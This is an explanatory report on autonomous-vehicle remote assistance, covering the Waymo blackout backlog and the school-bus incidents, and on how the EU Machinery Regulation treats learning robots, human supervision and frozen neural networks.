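Waymo calls the frequency of its cars' requests for remote help a trade secret that would show competitors how fast its engineering is progressing. It also argues that the raw number would mislead, since its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers, and the number of requests per mile has been falling. May Mobility says that companies count sessions differently, and Nuro says that disclosing operational details could create security risks. Motional gives a partial answer, saying that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent, but these shares don't show whether the total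 number of interactions rose or fell.

Waymo's published figures set only a loose upper limit on how often its remote agents answer requests from cars. Seventy agents on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week. If each request took 30 seconds and the agents never paused, they could answer 1.4 million requests in that time. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, so the rate could be as high as about one request every three miles.

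The companies are right that a raw count of requests would be hard to compare. Regulators could define a common measure, such as the number of answered requests per 1,000 miles and the share that changed what the vehicle did. A high rate would not necessarily make a service unsafe, since a cautious car may request confirmation of a correct decision. In his request for a federal investigation, Markey (2026) accepts that remote assistance is not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup. Frequent requests become a problem, however, when many cars need answers at once.

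### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a junction where everyone must stop and take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes they first sent an agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that these requests spiked and created a backlog. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer.

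Fortune describes cars that stopped in the middle of junctions, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. One resident counted five at the traffic light outside his home. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

Waymo has not published the number of requests, but assumed figures can show how such a backlog forms. Suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 140 a minute. If the cars send 200 a minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute and reaches 600 after ten minutes. A car that joins the queue then waits more than four minutes for an agent. Even if requests fall to 100 a minute, the agents need another 15 minutes to clear the backlog.

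A real queue would grow more slowly, because a car that is waiting at one dark signal cannot ask about the next. Suppose there are 1,000 cars, and each sends a request after every five minutes of driving. They start by sending 200 requests a minute. As more cars stop to wait, fewer are left to ask, and the queue stops growing when 700 cars are moving and 300 are standing still. The result depends strongly on how often the cars ask:

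| Driving time between requests | Requests per minute at the start | Cars standing still once the queue settles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 100 | about 50 |
| 5 minutes | 200 | 300 |
| 3 minutes | 333 | 580 |
| 2 minutes | 500 | 720 |

Cutting requests from 200 to 100 a minute reduces the number of stopped cars by more than four-fifths. Halving the time per answer would have the same effect.

Waymo chose to have its cars request fewer confirmations. It had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early on, when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Its cars now receive information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This should shorten the queue, but agents will no longer confirm some crossings. The company also promised to improve its emergency plans and its training for police and fire crews.

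Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He blamed how the company managed its operations, and thought it should have suspended the service as soon as the cars had difficulty. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when stopped robotaxis could block fire engines.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car should arguably count as Level 3 if it waits for help in a moving lane where a human driver would not stop. A Level 4 car should keep driving safely or reach a place where it can wait without creating much risk. Smith has been asking SAE to set a minimum standard for such a stop.

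Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith also suspected that the company might have managed its queue of requests poorly. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which agents answered them mattered. If the first car in a line of five is waiting for an answer, the fourth can't move even after an agent helps it. A system that treats every request separately could waste much of its agents' time.

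### A wrong answer about a school bus

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, because children may be crossing the road. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials counted at least 19 times in autumn 2025 when Waymo's cars illegally passed such a bus. The cars sometimes slowed or stopped and then drove on. Waymo identified a software fault, updated its cars on 17 November and recalled 3,067 of them in December. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company refused a request to suspend its service in school districts and said that its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers.

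On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car without passengers approached a school bus from the opposite direction in Austin. Children were boarding the bus, which had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then prompted a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), does not explain the agent's mistake, and investigators have not yet determined the probable cause.

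Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked a US licence or saw an outdated picture. The agent's location makes a licensing problem less likely, and a delay of a fraction of a second is a poor explanation because the stop arms stayed out throughout. The office also asks why the car followed unsafe advice, which is harder to answer. A car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because its own sensors detect the cyclist. In Austin, the car asked about something it was unsure of, so it may have had no firm evidence to contradict the answer. Robots that use KnowNo to ask for help also depend on getting a correct answer.

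A safer rule would have kept the car stopped until a second agent agreed that it could pass the bus. A car that passes a bus whose signals are on may hit a child, whereas waiting when the signals are off delays traffic for perhaps half a minute. If each agent is wrong once in 100 answers and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000. A second agent would help less if the same unclear image misled them both, and in a blackout every second opinion would lengthen the queue.

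Five human drivers also passed the same bus illegally that morning, so it is reasonable for Waymo to compare its cars with people, but the result is disputed. Koopman's rough calculation in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* puts Waymo's record on school buses at perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. Waymo also reports 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over its first 127 million miles, but cars with a low overall crash rate can still have a specific fault that has not yet hurt anyone.

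Incidents continued after the recall. The NTSB is also investigating a case from 25 March 2026, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Its other investigations include cases in which Waymo's cars drove past lowered railway barriers. The published accounts do not show whether a remote agent contributed to any of these incidents.

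## European law on learning machinery

Most civilian robots that companies sell or use in the European Union will have to comply with *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, though road vehicles have their own approval rules. The regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027 (the text as first published gave 14 January). Lawmakers wrote it partly because the directive did not fully cover machines that can learn new actions and work with little human control. A company that builds a robot for its own use has the same duties as one that sells robots.

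Annex III of the regulation lists safety requirements that every machine must meet, but does not prescribe technical solutions. Manufacturers usually show that they comply by following recognised standards such as ISO 10218, though they may do so in other ways. In April 2026, the Commission was still preparing its first list of such standards under the new regulation, according to draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026).

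Companies may still show a non-compliant robot at a trade fair or demonstration if a sign makes its non-compliance clear and people are adequately protected. This condition matters for humanoids because several of the incidents reported in 2026 happened at shows or demonstrations.

### Rules for machines that learn

Annex III has three special rules for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy:

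- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
- If software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data about its safety decisions. The data must remain available for one year in case an authority asks for proof of compliance.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

Other rules cover all machines but affect learning ones most. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. If an arm has a safety limit of 250 mm/s, it must have no way to raise that limit, even if it learns that it could finish sooner at 300 mm/s. Machines must also keep a log of interventions and of new versions of their safety software for five years.

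The risk assessment must cover any changes in behaviour that the manufacturer intends and can foresee, including planned software updates. If someone later makes an unplanned change that creates a hazard and requires new guards or similar protection, that person takes on the manufacturer's duties and must have the machine assessed again.

Annex III also requires designers to reduce fatigue and stress as far as possible for the people who work with a machine. Designers should avoid both a work rate set by the machine and monitoring that requires long concentration. These principles address the repetitive work at Amazon's picking stations and the problem of supervising a reliable machine, but the annex sets no numerical limit on work rate or monitoring time.

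The rules on emergency stops seem to allow a humanoid to sit down before its power goes off. A stop must end the danger as quickly as possible without creating new risks, and it may trigger protective movements first.

### What a remote supervisor may see and do

Annex III adds rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which travels and works without constant input from an operator. These machines must stay in an enclosed, protected zone or detect nearby people, animals and obstacles, and some must do both.

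Where relevant, such a machine also needs a supervisory function that lets a person monitor it from a distance. The supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time, but the machine has to give a complete and accurate view of its operation, movement and position, and alert the supervisor to any present or impending danger that requires intervention. The machine must not operate if the supervisory function is not active.

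The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. A mobile robot that asks which of two bowls to pick up would apparently need a separate channel for the answer. The machine must also carry out its own safety functions whatever the supervisor orders. If a supervisor restarts a warehouse robot without noticing a person behind a pallet, the robot must still detect that person and stop.

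The supervisor's controls are allowed to work only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or by camera, and the machine's protective devices are working. This is sensible for starting a machine, but taken literally, it would also require the remote stop to be disabled when a camera failed. Lawmakers probably did not intend this, and a designer can avoid the problem by making the machine stop automatically when the camera picture is lost.

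In *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, Mahler (2024) notes that the regulation does not specify when a machine needs human supervision or how a company should organise it. The section on supervision also sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise. A company could therefore assign 40 robots to one supervisor, and that section would not require it to test what happens when ten send alerts at once.

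### Which learned parts need outside assessment

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but the regulation requires an independent assessor, called a notified body, for six categories. Most of the categories listed in the European Parliament's summary of the law are conventional products such as vehicle lifts. The last two are safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and machines with built-in systems of this kind. For these machines, the notified body assesses only the learned safety system. If that system has already passed an assessment as a separate product, the machine does not need another assessment because of it.

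A learned task policy therefore does not need outside assessment merely because it moves the arm. The requirement depends on whether the learned part performs a safety function:

| Part of a robot arm | Outside assessment |
|---|---|
| Learned task policy with no safety function | Not required |
| Built-in speed monitor with fixed rules | Not required |
| Neural network that keeps learning and stops the arm when it detects a person | Required |
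| The same network, frozen before sale | Disputed |

A person detector sold separately is on a second list even if it contains no machine learning. Its manufacturer can avoid assessment by a notified body only by fully applying harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

### Whether a frozen model is self-evolving

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Most neural networks in use today learn during training, after which their developers fix the parameters. A narrow reading of the term excludes such networks because their response to a given input no longer changes, while a broad reading includes them because their behaviour evolved during training.

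Recital 55, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, supports the narrow reading. It excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. Annex III also refers to hazards that arise during a machine's life from the intended evolution of its behaviour, which suggests changes after sale. Mahler's comparison of the regulation's idea of self-learning with the AI Act's "adaptiveness after deployment" also fits this reading.

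Intertek (2025), a testing company, takes the broad view and explicitly includes networks trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen. It argues that a learned system is unpredictable because of how it was made, whether or not it is still learning. It cites no court or authority for this interpretation, and it would gain from a wider requirement because it sells assessments of AI systems.

Still, the text gives the broad reading some support. In recital 54, the European Union justifies outside assessment by citing the systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data. A frozen person detector can depend on its training data and be just as opaque as one that keeps learning. If its training images showed nobody crouching, it may miss a worker who bends down to pick up a screw, and it cannot learn from the mistake. The exclusion in recital 55 also has two parts, covering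 systems that cannot learn and whose behaviour is programmed. A frozen network may meet the first condition, but nobody programmed its behaviour in the ordinary sense.

The narrow reading fits the word "evolving" better, but the broad one fits the reasons for the rule. Regular updates make the distinction harder to apply. If a company retrains its person detector every week and sends a frozen copy to each robot, the robots' behavior changes from one month to the next even though no copy learns.

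The dispute also affects the three special rules in Annex III, which use nearly the same phrase. On the narrow reading, a robot arm with a frozen policy does not have to meet these rules, but it must still meet all the general requirements. The Commission is preparing a guide that could clarify the term. IBF Solutions, which sells machinery safety services, reports that draft chapters on Annex III are available and may still change. Such guides do not bind the courts, so only the EU's Court of Justice or an amendment could settle the question definitively.

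### The 2026 amendment

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classes a safety component of a machine as a high-risk AI system if the component or machine needs outside assessment. A person detector trained by machine learning could therefore have been subject to both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's high-risk duties. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) stopped those duties from applying directly to machinery.

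The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to Annex III by delegated act, a form of secondary law that the Parliament or the Council can block. According to Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026), the new requirements must reflect subjects including risk management, data governance, technical documentation, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

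These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend this by another two, so the Commission would need to finish by about the start of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline.

Industry supports the change, arguing that manufacturers should not have to put one machine through two assessments. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, explains that a manufacturer should no longer need a separate AI Act assessment for a safety component. About 98 per cent of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized, and a firm with 20 employees may have nobody who specialises in AI law.

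The saving may be smaller than this suggests. According to Mahler, the AI Act already allowed a learned safety component to be assessed under the machinery procedure, with the AI requirements added. But manufacturers would still have faced overlapping rules. For example, the Machinery Regulation requires them to keep data on safety decisions for one year, while the AI Act requires them to keep event logs for at least six months. A single set of rules would at least avoid arguments over which records satisfy which law.

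The objection is that workers will have weaker protection until the delegated act applies. For more than 18 months after January 2027, a company could sell a machine with a learned safety component without meeting the AI Act's duties on training data or incident reports. However, workers would have waited just as long if machinery had stayed under the AI Act, because the same amendment postponed those duties for AI in other regulated products until August 2028. The Machinery Regulation's own requirements, including outside assessment, will also apply in the meantime.

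The postponement would therefore cause the delay for workers, unless the Commission misses its deadline. The article that sets the deadline specifies no consequence for missing it.

The transfer could also leave workers less informed in the long term. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. It no longer applies to machinery, and it is not among the articles that the delegated act must reflect. Other EU laws still require employers to inform workers about risks in general, but workers may not learn that the device meant to detect them is a neural network.

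### A frozen arm behind a fence

Suppose a company sells a robot arm that follows spoken instructions. A vision-language-action model, frozen after training, chooses the motions. The arm works behind a fence, and opening the gate stops it. A separate circuit without machine learning also stops the arm if it exceeds 1 m/s.

The company can assess this arm itself on either reading of the law, because the fence, the gate switch and the speed monitor perform the safety functions. If it replaced the fence with a frozen network that detects people, the need for a notified body would depend on the disputed term. The three special rules depend on the same term, so a cautious company would prepare to meet them. Some of its duties are much easier to test than others:

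| Duty | What engineers can do today | What the regulation leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within the movement space | Limit the arm's reach and measure its stopping distance | Little |
| Protect the safety limits from changes | Put the speed monitor on a circuit that the model cannot alter | Little |
| Record safety decisions | Log the speed, the limit and every stop | How much the record must explain |
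| Allow correction at all times | Provide a stop button and manual control | Whether stopping the arm counts as correcting it |
| Communicate planned actions | Show the target and the path on a screen | How to check that a stated reason is the real one |
| Stay within the defined task | Restrict the instructions that the arm accepts | How broad a task may be, and how to detect a departure from it |

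The movement space is the easiest to check. An arm with the same reaction time and brakes as the earlier factory arm travels 0.25 m while stopping from 1 m/s. If a position monitor triggers the stop at least that far inside the fence, the arm cannot reach the fence. The company also has to consider what the arm may drop or throw. An object released 1 m above the floor, moving horizontally at 1 m/s, lands about 0.45 m away, so the fence needs panels or a mesh fine enough to stop it.

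Recording the speed monitor's decisions is also easy. A hundred readings a second, at 16 bytes each, take up about 50 GB a year. But the rule covers only software that performs a safety function, so the company might not have to keep the model's camera images or actions. An inspector could then see that the monitor stopped the arm at 1.05 m/s, but not what input led the model to speed the arm up.

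Where relevant, a learning machine must communicate its planned actions to its operators, including what it is going to do and why, so showing them its path is not enough. Software could generate an explanation such as "I am moving the cup to reach the plate", but this might have little to do with the calculations that moved the arm. A display of the next movement is easier to check, because engineers can compare it with what the arm then does.

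### The meaning of a defined task

The regulation defines machinery partly as linked parts joined "for a specific application". A recital describes this application as the well-defined operations for which the product is designed. A general-purpose robot fits this definition less easily than a circular saw, because people buy it so that they can decide on its operations later. Mahler notes that users often choose a robot's tasks and working area, and that both can change with a new command, a software update or a different gripper. He leaves the problem to future standards.

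A company could define the task narrowly, for example as moving 40 listed plastic parts from a tray to a box. Software could then reject any instruction that does not match the list. But the arm may still carry out a permitted instruction wrongly, for example by picking up a pair of red scissors instead of a red plastic part. The arm would stay inside the fence and below 1 m/s, so neither safety measure would stop it. A broad definition, such as "handling household objects", would be easy to comply with but would exclude almost nothing.

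To detect a departure from the task, a monitor would have to recognise what the arm is doing, and the vision-language models that Tabbara and colleagues tested missed many rule violations. The monitor would itself be a learned system. If the company relied on it for safety, under the broad reading a notified body would have to assess it, although the model that chooses the motions would need no outside assessment.

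Tests of the arm alone would give limited assurance. If it followed 1,000 varied instructions without leaving its task, it could still leave its task on up to about 0.3 per cent of instructions, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At 1,000 instructions a day, that would be about three times a day, even if users gave the same mixture of instructions as the testers.

The company could instead define the task by hazards it can measure or control. It might limit the arm to objects under 2 kg that are neither sharp nor hot, and cap the force of its grip. Sensors in the joints can estimate weight, and a thermal camera can detect heat. The people who load the workspace would still have to keep knives out of it. This definition would prevent many injuries, but an authority might not accept it as a task, because it describes what the arm may handle rather than what it is supposed to do.

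Annex III accepts a machine that cannot fully meet a requirement with current technology, provided that it comes as close as possible. A company could rely on this for a general-purpose arm, but it would have to show that no better way to keep the arm within its task was available. As task monitors improve, this will become harder to show for new machines.
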